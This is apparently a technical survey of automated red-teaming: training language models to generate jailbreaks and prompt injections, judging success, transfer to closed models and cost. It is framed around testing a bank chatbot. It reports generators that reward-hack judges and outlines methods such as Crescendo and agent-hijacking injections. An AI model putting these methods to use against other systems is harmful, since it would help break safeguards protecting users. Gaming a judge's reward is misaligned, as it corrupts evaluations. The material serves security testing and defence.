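Most of the improvement over the first stage came from ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This took about two hours, compared with almost 42 for the GFlowNet stage when the target was Llama-2-7b-chat. But the fine-tuning depends on the GFlowNet for its examples. The novelty-reward method, tried as a replacement, produced no usable prompts against Llama-2-7b-chat, while the GFlowNet produced 9,021. The generator trained on those prompts succeeded 62.7% of the time, with a mean cosine distance of 0.68.

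Training for 5,000 updates would require about 1.6 million replies from the target, because each update uses 128 prompts, half of them new, and each new prompt needs five replies. That is probably too many for a closed model.

### Giving the generator many goals

A tester can also prevent some repetition by giving the generator many different tasks. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI first had a language model write a large set of goals, each with a yes-or-no criterion for success. They then used RL to train a generator that received one goal at a time.

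Even with varied goals, the generator tended to use the same format for all of them, such as a request for a satirical article. The team therefore had it make several attempts at each goal. Before each new attempt, it saw its earlier prompts and whether they had worked. The reward was a product:

$$R = R_{success} \times R_{example} \times R_{novelty} \times R_{length}$$

The success term comes from the judge. On the first attempt, the example term rewards similarity to a plain request for the same goal, which keeps the generator on topic. On later attempts, the novelty term is 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. The length term discourages padding. The team multiplied the terms so that a generator can't make up for failing at one by doing well at another.

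In one version, the novelty term compared only the style of prompts. The team removed the part of each embedding that the goals could account for and compared the rest. Two prompts about different crimes in the same satirical format would count as near-copies.

The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the generators were about the size of GPT-3.5 and had no safety training. In the jailbreak test, higher diversity means more varied prompts:

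| Method | Success (%) | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example, no training | 1 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| RL for success alone | 96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| RL with an earlier novelty reward ("curiosity") | 69 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| RL with generated goals, one attempt | 89 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| The same, several attempts | 86 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, several attempts, novelty of style | 79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

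The full method's success rate is 17 percentage points lower, but its diversity of style is nearly ten times as high. Results varied between runs, with a spread of 13 points on the 79% figure.

The success column counts any reply that OpenAI's general moderation classifier flags, whether or not the reply achieves the assigned goal. When Beutel and colleagues checked replies against the criterion for each goal, the one-attempt method succeeded 15% of the time and the versions with several attempts only 3%. The reward averaged these two measures, and the generators learned to trigger the moderation classifier and largely ignored the goal. This didn't happen in a separate test on prompt injection, where the goal's criterion was the only measure of success. There the full method succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% for the untrained generator.

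### Trading success against variety

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, treat success and variety as competing aims and let the tester choose the balance. The team, from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, gives the generator a written safety policy, such as a definition of violent crime, and lets it choose its own examples. It then reports several scores:

- **Coverage** is the share of policies on which more than 10% of the generator's prompts succeed. The team used 14 policies from Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard.
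- **Diversity** is the number of distinct topics among 1,000 successful prompts for a policy. A program estimates it by grouping similar embeddings.
- **Fidelity** is how closely the prompts resemble what real users write. A small language model tuned on real user prompts scores how predictable the text is, and a score of 1 would mean that the generated prompts are as predictable as the real ones.

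The generator was Gemma 3 27B, and the target was Llama 3.1 8B. The team sent each prompt five times and counted it as a success only if Llama Guard judged all five replies unsafe. It then trained the generator with DPO on pairs of successful and unsuccessful prompts, and adjusted variety and fidelity by changing which pairs it included. To increase variety, it started with a larger pool of pairs and repeatedly deleted one of the two most similar successes. To increase fidelity, it added pairs in which both prompts succeeded but one read more like a real user's.

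| Generator | Policies covered, of 14 | Average ASR (%) | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 | 21.1 | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained for success | 13 | 56.2 | 182 | 0.433 |
| With near-copies removed | 12 | 52.5 | 346 | 0.436 |
| With fidelity pairs added | 12 | 50.9 | 169 | 0.553 |
| With both changes | 12 | 48.4 | 321 | 0.506 |

Training for success alone again reduced variety, though far less than in the RL studies. Removing near-copies almost doubled the number of topics and lowered ASR by under four points. The version with both changes beat the untrained generator on every measure. Hu and colleagues also trained the target to refuse this version's prompts and then retrained the generator. After two such rounds, the generator still had an ASR of 39.4% and covered 306 topics.

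Removing near-copies is probably the easiest of these methods for a small team to copy, because it only changes the training file. The number of topics depends on how finely the program divides them, but the version with near-copies removed covered more topics at every setting the team tried. A topic count can still miss other kinds of repetition, since a generator might cover 300 topics but put the same fictional story around every request.

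### When a diversity reward makes training collapse

Padmakumar and colleagues tried to increase variety through the RL reward, with mixed results. Without a reward for variety, their trained generators' successful attacks were slightly less varied than those of the untrained Qwen3-8B. They then used the untrained model's attacks as a reference set and rewarded the generator for writing prompts unlike them.

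With this reward and one epoch of training against Qwen3-8B, success fell slightly on familiar goals but rose on unseen ones, and the successful attacks became more varied than the untrained model's. Training collapsed when the same reward was used with the settings that had previously given the best results, three epochs against Gemma. The generator then almost never succeeded, even on familiar goals.

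The team lacked the computing time to try other weights for the two rewards. The collapse may have happened because NVIDIA added the rewards, whereas OpenAI multiplied them. With addition, an unusual prompt that fails still earns some reward, so when every prompt in a group fails, training reinforces only how unusual they are. The reference set is also a weak point, because a generator could score well against it by writing the same unusual prompt repeatedly.

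### Classifiers, rubrics and detectors

All of these methods depend on the judge, and judges fall into roughly three types. A safety classifier is a model trained to label harmful text. A model judge is a general chat model with written instructions, often a rubric of questions about the reply. A programmatic detector applies fixed rules, such as searching for a four-digit number.

Safety classifiers are quick and consistent, but only on the kinds of harm in their training data. Lee and colleagues found that an older hate-speech classifier gave high toxicity scores, between 0.72 and 0.96, to plain refusals from Llama-2-7b-chat. The requests mentioned violence or hatred, and the classifier apparently reacted to the words. Both the generator and those trained with ordinary RL learned to write prompts that triggered this error. Llama Guard scored the same refusals at 0.02 or below, so the team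 switched to it for target models with safety training.

Model judges can assess almost any goal that a tester can describe, but their accuracy varies widely. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human majority votes on 596 replies. A classifier from HarmBench, a standard red-teaming benchmark, caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Three model judges wrongly flagged few replies but caught only between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. For every 100 replies that people judged harmful, the classifier would flag about 117 replies in total and the weakest model judge about 7. The replies came from the classifier's own validation set, which may favour it.

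Changing the judge can reverse a comparison between targets. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that, under a rule-based judge, succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which makes Haiku the more vulnerable model. Judges don't always disagree this much. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave very similar success rates when judging replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such agreement is some evidence that the scores are accurate, but two judges can make the same mistakes.

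Programmatic detectors check for exactly what they were written to detect and miss everything else. The garak malware detector checks only whether a reply contains code, because no program can reliably tell whether code is malicious. Padmakumar and colleagues found that it missed replies in PowerShell and some in Python. It also counted a reply as a success when the target had refused the harmful part and supplied something harmless.

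In early experiments, they trained a generator for one goal at a time, with a garak detector supplying the reward. The generator learned to ask for a script "for security purposes", which was vague enough for the target to accept and usually produced some code. Sometimes it copied the example in its instructions. After the team switched to many goals and rubric judges, the prompts became longer and more specific, often with role-play, and the researchers found no significant reward hacking. They made both changes together, so the experiment doesn't show which helped more. They also found that having the target judge its own replies during training generally worked better than using Qwen3-8B.

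### How false positives inflate the ASR

Let $s$ be the true success rate, $f$ the share of harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags, and $m$ the share of harmful replies that it misses. The measured rate is

$$ASR = s(1 - m) + (1 - s)f$$

*ATTCK-R* (2026), a study of long jailbreak conversations, estimates $f$ at about 0.12 and $m$ at about 0.15 for its judge. With those values:

| True success rate | Measured ASR | Share of measured successes that are false |
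|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.0% | 100% |
| 2% | 13.5% | 87% |
| 20% | 26.6% | 36% |
| 50% | 48.5% | 12% |
| 90% | 77.7% | 2% |

The same judge gives a nearly correct attack success rate (ASR) for a target that fails half the time, but one that is far too high for a target that almost never fails. *ATTCK-R* estimates the resulting error in its ASR at about 2.5 percentage points in either direction, but by this formula the error is that small only if the true rate is between about 35% and 54%. For a well-defended closed model, most of the reported successes could be false.

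Repeated attempts make this worse. If a judge wrongly flags 12% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, a bot that never reveals anything would still have an ASR@25 of 96% ($1 - 0.88^{25}$). Real errors tend to cluster on similar replies, so the inflation would usually be smaller. The rule in *Jailbreak-Zero* that all five replies must be unsafe removes most random false flags, but it doesn't help if the judge wrongly flags the same kind of reply every time.

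A tester who knows both error rates can solve the formula for $s$:

$$s = \frac{ASR - f}{1 - f - m}$$

Correcting for the judge's error rate lowers a measured ASR of 13.5% to 2%. This correction works for a fixed set of prompts, but RL trains the generator to find prompts whose replies the judge flags, including replies it flags wrongly. An error rate measured on ordinary replies will therefore probably be too low for replies to a trained generator's prompts. Scoring the final test with a judge not used in training reduces this problem. Padmakumar and colleagues did this, whereas Lee and colleagues and Hu and colleagues used Llama Guard for both training and scoring.

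### What people checked

The *ATTCK-R* error rates are based on the most careful human check in these studies. Two doctoral students in cybersecurity independently rated 300 randomly chosen conversations for severity and settled their disagreements by discussion. The team discarded broken conversations, leaving 279. On these, the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B was the best of three judges, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 86%. GPT-4o-mini scored 66% and Qwen3-8B 62%. In the MART study, human annotators rated far fewer of the original target's answers unsafe than the reward model did.

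The studies of variety relied on less formal reading. Beutel and colleagues read sample attacks and noticed that those from the "curiosity" method seemed fairly uniform, although the method's diversity score was four times that of plain RL. Hu and colleagues inspected prompts by hand to decide how much two could overlap before they counted as copies. Padmakumar and colleagues found the detector's mistakes by reading examples but didn't measure how common those mistakes were.

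For the bank's bot, checking every flagged reply by hand may be quick. If the judge flags 135 of 1,000 replies, one person can read all 135 in an afternoon and remove every false positive, without estimating an error rate. Reading a random sample of the other 865 would give a rough idea of what the judge missed. The same person can group the confirmed successes by approach, and the number of distinct approaches will be more useful to the bank in deciding what to fix than an average cosine distance.

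## Whether prompts found on open targets work on closed ones

Suppose the bank's bot runs on a closed model. A tester can train the generator against that model and pay for every message, or train it against an open-weight model on local machines and send the bot only the finished prompts. The second way is cheap and private, but it depends on transfer, meaning that the prompts must also work on a target the generator wasn't trained against. In recent tests, prompts found on open models have transferred fairly often to some closed models and rarely, or not at all, to the most resistant ones.

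### What it costs to train against the closed model

The bill for a direct run is

$$\text{cost} = m \times n \times \frac{t_{in}\,p_{in} + t_{out}\,p_{out}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts in each training step and $n$ the number of steps. The target reads $t_{in}$ tokens and writes $t_{out}$ for each prompt, at prices of $p_{in}$ and $p_{out}$ per million tokens. Prices differ between models and change often, so assume $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.

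Bullwinkel and colleagues probably sent 32 messages to GPT-4.1 in each of 200 steps. If the target reads and writes 500 tokens per message, one exchange costs 0.6 cents and the whole run costs about $38. The table applies the same assumed prices to larger runs. The query counts follow from the papers, but the token counts are assumptions.

| Run | Queries to the target | Tokens read and written per query | Cost |
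|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 6,400 | 500 and 500 | $38 |
| Padmakumar and colleagues, three epochs | 543,000 | 500 and 500 | $3,300 |
| Lee and colleagues, 5,000 updates | 1.6 million | 500 and 500 | $9,600 |
| Chen and colleagues, full benchmark | Up to 246,740 | 20,000 and 1,000 | Up to $12,300 |

The last run is expensive because its targets are agents, which process their instructions and documents again at every step of a task. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen to write prompt injections. They allowed up to 260 attempts on each of the 949 cases in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, but cut the test to 144 cases for Claude 3.5 Sonnet because of the cost.

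A tester with a small budget may be able to train against a provider's cheap models but not its best one. Yin and colleagues couldn't afford to train against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in its family. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a test of attacks on agents' stored memories, describes adapting its prompts to GPT-5 as too expensive at the scale required.

Cost limits direct training, and the provider's abuse monitoring or terms could also stop the run. These limits don't rule it out, though. Yin and colleagues trained through public services on invented tasks in a sandbox, and say they followed the providers' terms.

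### Text, token probabilities or full weights

An open target also gives the tester more information per query.

| Access | What the tester can see | What the generator can learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The reply | A judge's verdict on the reply |
| Token probabilities | How likely the target was to write a particular reply | A score that can improve before any attack succeeds |
| Full weights | The above, plus gradients and internal activations | Estimates of how each change in wording would affect the target |

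Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*, used the middle level. Their generator adds a few words to a harmful request, and the training procedure measures how close the target comes to complying:

$$\ell = -\sum_{t} \frac{1}{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $q$ the added text, and $y_t$ the $t$-th token of the reply the tester wants. The factor $1/t$ gives the first tokens the most weight, because a reply that starts by complying usually continues that way. A second term, left out here, keeps the added text readable.

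Suppose the unwanted reply from the bank's bot begins "The PIN is", and each word is one token. After one message, the bot gives the three words probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9, so the loss is 4.99. After another message, the first probability is 0.1 and the others are unchanged, so the loss falls to 2.68. The bot would refuse both messages most of the time, and a tester who sees only the refusals has to score them equally. The tester needs the probabilities to know that the second message came closer.

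If the target returns only text, neither this score nor the gradients are available. The generator then learns only from the judge, and if every attempt fails, it learns nothing. A service that lists the few most likely next tokens doesn't solve the problem, since the first word of the unwanted reply may not be on the list.

Chen and colleagues partly replaced the target's missing probabilities with feedback from GPT-4o-mini. It compared each new injection with the best one so far, and its confidence that the new one was better became part of the reward. Against GPT-5-nano on banking tasks, the generator succeeded in 36.6% of cases with this feedback and 25.0% without it. Against GPT-4.1-nano, an easier target, the feedback added less than three percentage points. GPT-4o-mini only estimates which injections will work on the target, so its score is a weaker guide than the target's own probabilities.

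### AdvPrompter and Atoxia

Paulus and colleagues started from the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2. Training alternates between searching for added text that lowers the loss and fine-tuning the generator on the results with LoRA. With the published settings, the search can score about 5,600 candidates for a single request, or 17.5 million over ten passes through 312 training requests, which is more queries than anyone would want to buy from a closed model's provider. Training against a 13-billion-parameter target took about 20 hours on two A100 processors.

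The generator's success rate varied widely with the model it practiced against. With ten attempts per request, the trained generator succeeded on 98.1% of test requests against the chat version of Falcon-7B and 7.7% against that of Llama 2. The Llama 2 rate rose to 46.1% when the team first fine-tuned the generator on prompts found against Vicuna-13B. These rates count a response as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrases. A stricter judge lowered the scores for two other targets by 11 to 15 points.

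AdvPrompter tested transfer by training its generator against Vicuna-13B and sending the resulting prompts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in versions from March and June 2023. The generator beat two earlier search methods on both models, even with one attempt per request. The earlier methods had to add the same text to every request, while the generator could adapt its wording to each.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Atoxia*, reversed the task. Their generator, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, reads a harmful answer and writes a question that might lead to it, together with the opening of a reply. Its RL reward is the logarithm of the probability that the target would write the harmful answer. The team trained it against Llama 2 or Llama 3 and then tested it on OpenAI's models, with these results for ten attempts per request:

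| Closed target | AdvPrompter, trained against Llama 2 (%) | Atoxia, trained against Llama 2 (%) | Atoxia, trained against Llama 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.7 | 91.4 | 84.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.6 | 44.2 | 45.2 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 61.5 | 54.8 |

AdvPrompter's prompts worked well on the oldest of the three models and poorly on the other two, which came out in 2024. Atoxia's prompts did better, but with a single attempt their best success rate on GPT-4o was 25.0%. GPT-4o also judged the replies, including its own.

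It isn't clear how much of Atoxia's success on GPT-4o came from training, because Du and colleagues report no GPT-4o result for the untrained generator, a Mistral model given the same instructions. A tester would need that comparison before deciding whether to pay for the training. On the open targets, the untrained model did nearly as well as the trained one. Against Llama 2 it succeeded on 42.3% of the requests within ten attempts, compared with 48.1% after training, and against Llama 3 training made no real difference (69.2% and 68.3%). Most of the effect may therefore come from pairing a question with the start of an answer. Du and colleagues also warn that the method may not work as well on newer models.

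### Tests on newer closed models

Newer models have since replaced every closed target in those two papers. There is little good evidence on whether prompts found on open models work on these newer ones, and at the end of 2025 *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* still listed open-to-closed transfer as future work.

Recent studies that start from open models mostly transfer individual prompts rather than a trained generator, so they test the bank tester's plan only indirectly. *JailBound* (2026) searched for prompts on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and sent them to a range of closed models:

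| Closed target | Average success of transferred prompts (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.5 |

The newer GPT and Gemini models in this table were easier to attack than their predecessors, but *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) found GPT-5 harder to attack than GPT-4.1. The success rate of its best method fell from 46.7% of goals to 18.7%, and the rates for PAIR and TAP fell from over 40% to zero. The two papers used different prompts, so their rates aren't comparable, and neither paper's rates reliably predict the result for a particular bot.

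Even within one study, the transfer success rate can depend heavily on the test cases. Chen and colleagues trained injections against GPT-5-nano and tried them on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The success rate was 1.7% on 16 banking tasks that shared one malicious goal, and 55.8% on eight pairs of tasks and goals drawn from several areas.

The clearest pattern comes from a public contest in writing prompt injections, which *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses. None of the attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a large open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, although 25% to 64% worked on other, more vulnerable models. The 44 attacks that worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model.

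A tester should practise on the most resistant open model that the generator can still sometimes jailbreak. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) similarly recommends larger open models as stand-ins for closed ones, because prompts found on smaller open models often failed on the largest. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025), prompts found on Llama 3.1 8B transferred best to closed models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while prompts found on more susceptible open models did worse.

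A low transfer rate can also be useful if the tester can do some training directly against the closed target. Yin and colleagues' generator, trained against three GPT models, succeeded within ten attempts on 35.5% of cases against Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.2. Further RL against Muse Spark raised that to 82.3%. But the three GPT models were closed too. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) proposed the joint training that failed against the GPT-5.6 models, and used an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the easy target. These studies don't establish that training against open models alone can give a generator its first few successes against a leading closed one.

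### Why a prompt stops working

Prompts can fail to transfer partly because the generator overfits, learning the weaknesses of the one model it trains against. The harder it optimises, the more specific its prompts may become. *JailBound* compared two sets of prompts, and those from the more aggressive search transferred less well to every closed model in its table. NVIDIA's generators transferred between open models, but none of those targets had the defences of a leading closed service.

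Safety training also differs between models. Yin and colleagues compared the prompts their generators wrote at different stages. The generator trained only on GPT-4o mini wrote prompts ordering the agent to abandon the user's task. These prompts worked on GPT-4o mini, but stronger models learn in training to reject text that openly contradicts the user.

Transfer can weaken even when the target has nothing to refuse. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) tuned text on Llama 3.1 8B to make language models rank a product higher in a list. The product's average position was 3.37 on that model and barely changed on three other open models, but worsened to 5.76 on GPT-5.1. This suggests that differences in ability and general training probably matter, as well as differences in safety training.

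A closed service may also add filters that a local copy of an open model lacks. In many of the GPT-5 trials in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack*, the model began to write a harmful reply, but a separate detection layer blocked it. Chen and colleagues accessed Claude 3.5 Sonnet through a reseller that added Amazon's filter, and they think this probably explains some of their low success rate against the model.

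Providers also change their services. Yin and colleagues trained a generator against Muse Spark 1.2, then tested it on version 1.3, which Meta says resists prompt injection better. Its success rate within ten attempts fell from 82.3% to 73.9%. The rate for the generator that had never trained against any Muse model fell from 35.5% to 22.0%, a much larger relative drop. An update may therefore weaken transferred prompts more than prompts developed against the service itself.

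Chance also affects whether a transferred prompt works, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In the public contest, the organisers reran successful attacks on the same models. For the Claude and GPT families, the attacks worked again at least 50% of the time, so as many as half the reruns may have failed. A tester who sends each transferred prompt only once will therefore miss some that work.

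### What a failed transfer says about the target

If 100 transferred messages fail to extract the PIN, the tester knows only that those messages didn't work on that day's version of the bot. The bot could still be quite weak. Even if the messages were independent and each had a 3% chance of working, all 100 would fail about 5% of the time.

Larger tests narrow the range without closing it. Before training against GPT-5.6-Terra, Yin and colleagues sent it 1,800 injections from a generator that had practised on GPT-5-nano, and all of them failed. The highest success rate consistent with this at 95% confidence is

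$$1 - 0.05^{1/1800} \approx 0.17\%$$

At that rate, about 17 of another 10,000 attempts would succeed. The bound also applies only to that generator. After an intermediate stage of training, a new version succeeded in 1.9% of attempts on the same tasks.

A failed attack may not mean that the model resisted it. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 kept asking for clarification before acting, while AgentDojo is designed for agents that act immediately. Asking first may be a good defence, but AgentDojo can't measure how good because it can't handle the agent's questions.

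Before reporting that the bank's bot resisted the prompts, the tester should resend them to the open model to confirm that they still work there, and try each one several times on the bot. The replies may show whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter, which matters if the bank plans to change supplier. A confirmed success needs much less interpretation, because if even one transferred prompt gets the bot to reveal the PIN, the bank has a weakness to fix, wherever the prompt came from.

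### Using the prompts for defence

Prompts that transfer poorly can still be useful as training data. Paulus and colleagues had their generators write 2,000 adversarial prompts for each of two open models, paired every prompt with a refusal, and fine-tuned the models on the pairs.

| Target | ASR, one attempt (%) | ASR@6 (%) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B before | 43.3 | 81.8 | 47.1 |
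| Vicuna-7B after | 0.9 | 3.8 | 46.9 |
| Mistral-7B before | 58.7 | 93.3 | 59.4 |
| Mistral-7B after | 0.0 | 1.9 | 59.1 |

The improvement is large and the models lost almost no general knowledge, but the same generators wrote both the training and test prompts. When the team trained the generators further against the hardened models, the attacks were about a third as effective as they had been on the original models. That is still a real gain, but a much smaller one than the table shows.

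The default judge is also biased towards models trained this way, because it looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which the fine-tuning taught them to use. A model that apologised to every request would score 0% here, and a multiple-choice exam such as MMLU might not reveal the problem. A developer who trains on transferred prompts should include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, as Jiang and colleagues did in WildJailbreak, and test on attacks from another source.

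Only the provider can retrain a closed model, but an outside tester can give it the prompts and keep a copy for later checks. Old prompts are worth keeping because a model can lose its resistance to them when it trains on new ones. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, who train a generator and its target against each other, therefore store each successful attack with counts of its successes $s$ and failures $f$, and estimate the chance that it still works as

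$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + s}{2 + s + f}$$

Before each round, the program multiplies both counts by 0.9 so that old results gradually matter less. An attack that has worked once starts with $s = 1$ and an estimate of 0.67. The estimate drops to 0.49 if the attack fails in the next round, and to 0.38 if it fails again. The program deletes an attack only when its estimate is below 0.45 and its two counts add up to more than 2, so this attack survives the first failure but not the second.

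Yu and colleagues use these estimates to choose which attacks the target trains on, but a tester could also use such estimates to decide which messages to resend whenever the bank's supplier updates its model. With a few hundred stored messages, each check would cost a few dollars at the prices assumed above.

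## What is lost when the generator is weaker than the target

A weaker generator finds fewer of the target's failures, and the loss grows quickly as the gap in ability widens. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) measured this for generators that were prompted but not trained to attack. Training recovers much of the loss on the kinds of failure the generator was trained to find, but less on new kinds. There is little evidence on whether it recovers the loss in long conversations with leading closed models.

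### More than 600 pairs of models

Panfilov and colleagues published their study in May 2025 and revised it in February 2026. They tested 22 open-weight generators against 29 targets, for more than 600 pairs. The goals were the first 50 "behaviours" in HarmBench, each a description of something a model should refuse to produce. A generator had up to 25 attempts at each goal, so testing one pair with one method took up to 1,250 attempts. The result for each pair is the attack success rate within 25 attempts per goal (ASR@25).

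The team used four methods that steer the generator through its instructions. One of them, Crescendo, begins with a harmless question and moves towards the attack's goal in small steps over a conversation. The team measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam with up to ten answer options per question.

More capable models were better attackers, and attack success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the generator. Attack success also correlated with the generator's scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro.

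Most earlier studies tried one or two generators on a handful of targets, which makes it hard to tell a good attacker from an easy target. This study tested the same generators on many targets of different strengths. But with only 50 goals, if the true rate for any one generator-target pair is 31%, the measured rate will typically be off by six or seven percentage points by chance. The overall trend is therefore much more reliable than a comparison between two generators.

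### The capability-gap formula

Panfilov and colleagues define the gap between generator and target as

$$d = \text{logit}(g) - \text{logit}(t)$$

where $g$ is the generator's MMLU-Pro score and $t$ the target's, both as fractions between 0 and 1. The logit of a fraction $p$ is the natural logarithm of its odds:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A model that answers three questions correctly for every one it gets wrong scores 0.75. Its odds are 3, and its logit is about 1.10. The gap is positive when the generator is the stronger model and negative when it is the weaker one. For the median target, the fitted relationship is

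$$\text{logit}(ASR) = 1.73d - 0.79$$

The logit on the left keeps the predicted success rate between 0% and 100%, whereas a straight line fitted to the rates themselves could go outside that range. To convert the result to a rate, a tester computes $1/(1 + e^{-x})$, where $x$ is the right-hand side of the equation.

| | Generator's score | Target's score | $d$ | $1.73d - 0.79$ | Predicted ASR@25 |
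|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal models | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | −0.79 | 31% |
| Stronger generator | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 57% |
| Weaker generator | 0.62 | 0.85 | −1.25 | −2.94 | 5% |

A generator that scores the same as its target succeeds on 31% of the goals, whatever the score. To succeed on half, it would need to score clearly higher, about 0.90 against a target that scores 0.85.

Under the formula, doubling the generator's odds on MMLU-Pro, with the target unchanged, multiplies the odds of a successful attack by $2^{1.73}$, or about 3.3. If the bank's bot runs on a model that scores 0.85, replacing a generator that scores 0.62 with one that scores 0.75 nearly doubles the generator's odds and raises the predicted success rate from 5% to 13%. With a generator that also scores 0.85, the predicted rate would be 31%.

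At a 5% success rate, a tester with 50 goals should expect to meet two or three and has about an 8% chance of meeting none, so the tester could easily conclude that the target is safe.

A low starting rate also leaves RL with very few successes to learn from. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 5% chance of succeeding within 25 attempts would mean a chance of about 0.2% per attempt.

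### How far to trust the formula

The formula describes the median target, and some targets are far from it. Early Llama models were harder to attack than their benchmark scores would suggest. AdvPrompter succeeded almost every time against the chat version of Falcon-7B but rarely against that of Llama 2. Neither model was especially capable, so safety training must explain much of the difference.

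Extra safety training would mainly lower the constant in the formula. If a well-defended target had a constant of −2.79 instead of −0.79, an equally capable generator would succeed on about 6% of goals, close to the rate predicted for the much weaker generator in the table. A tester therefore can't tell from a 6% success rate alone whether the generator is too weak or the target is well defended.

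The newest closed models probably combine both problems. The generator that Yin and colleagues trained directly against two GPT-5.6 models failed in all 5,600 attempts on each. A success rate of 0.2% per attempt would have produced about 11 successes per model. Those tests used prompt injections rather than HarmBench goals, so they don't contradict the formula, but they suggest that a tester shouldn't count on even the low rates it gives for weak generators.

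MMLU-Pro is also becoming a poor measure of the gap, because the best models now answer most of its questions correctly. Near the top of the scale, the logit turns small differences in score into large differences in $d$. If two models both score 0.95, the formula gives 31%. If the target's score then drops by one point to 0.94, the prediction rises to 39%. If both models started at 0.62, the same one-point drop would raise the prediction only to 33%. A few badly worded questions could therefore change the prediction for a leading model by more than a real improvement in the generator would.

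Saturation can also hide a capability gap. If a small open model and a leading closed one both score in the high 0.80s, they count as nearly equal in the formula, even if the closed model is much better at planning or noticing manipulation. For current models, the general finding that weaker generators do worse is more useful than the exact coefficients.

The correlation with social-science scores may arise because jailbreaks often work by persuasion, and a model that knows more psychology may be better at inventing a plausible reason for a request. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that providers should measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are, since this affects how well the models attack others. The evidence is only correlational, and models that do well in one subject tend to do well in the rest. Still, a tester choosing between two small models with the same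 overall score could reasonably prefer the one that does better on psychology to the one that does better on mathematics.

The formula contains no term for the judge's ability. This matters because testers can get a strong judge much more easily than a strong generator, by paying to use a closed model. A better judge gives the generator more accurate feedback and the tester a more accurate count, but it can't supply an attack idea that the generator didn't produce.

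Panfilov and colleagues didn't train their generators to attack, which is the biggest limitation for a tester who plans to train one. The formula relies on MMLU-Pro scores, which measure general knowledge and reasoning. These may be a fair guide to attacking ability among prompted models, because none of them has been trained to attack. Training changes how well a model attacks but leaves its MMLU-Pro score much the same, so the formula can't account for the change.

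### What makes a prompt complex

Some weaknesses show up in reply to a single message. Others require an attack that a small model finds hard to write or to carry through. Four features make an attack demanding:

- **Several turns.** The generator has to ask for something harmless now because it will be useful three messages later, which requires a plan.
- **A long, consistent scenario.** A made-up customer who opened an account in Leeds can't have opened it in Bristol ten messages later. The generator has to remember every detail it invented.
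- **Tool use.** If the bot can look up accounts or send emails, the generator needs to understand what each tool does and what information it takes. A request for a tool that the bot doesn't have will achieve nothing.
- **Adaptation to replies.** After a refusal, the generator has to work out what the bot objected to and change that part. A weak model often rephrases the whole message and keeps the part that caused the refusal.

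Small errors also accumulate over a conversation. Suppose one generator writes a suitable message 95% of the time and another 80% of the time, and a single unsuitable message ruins the attempt. Over ten turns, the better generator completes 60% of conversations without an error ($0.95^{10}$) and the weaker one 11% ($0.8^{10}$). In a real conversation, a generator can sometimes recover from a mistake, but this is hard once the target has identified the conversation as hostile, because the earlier messages remain in its context.

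Crescendo's results give some evidence that a weaker generator makes an attack less effective. The method did worse in the study by Panfilov and colleagues than in its original evaluation, which used GPT-4 as the generator, and they attribute the difference to that choice. The explanation is plausible because the generator has the difficult task of choosing each step based on the target's last reply. Differences in targets, goals and judges could also have contributed. Either way, testers can't assume that a method demonstrated with a leading closed model will work as well with an 8-billion-parameter open one.

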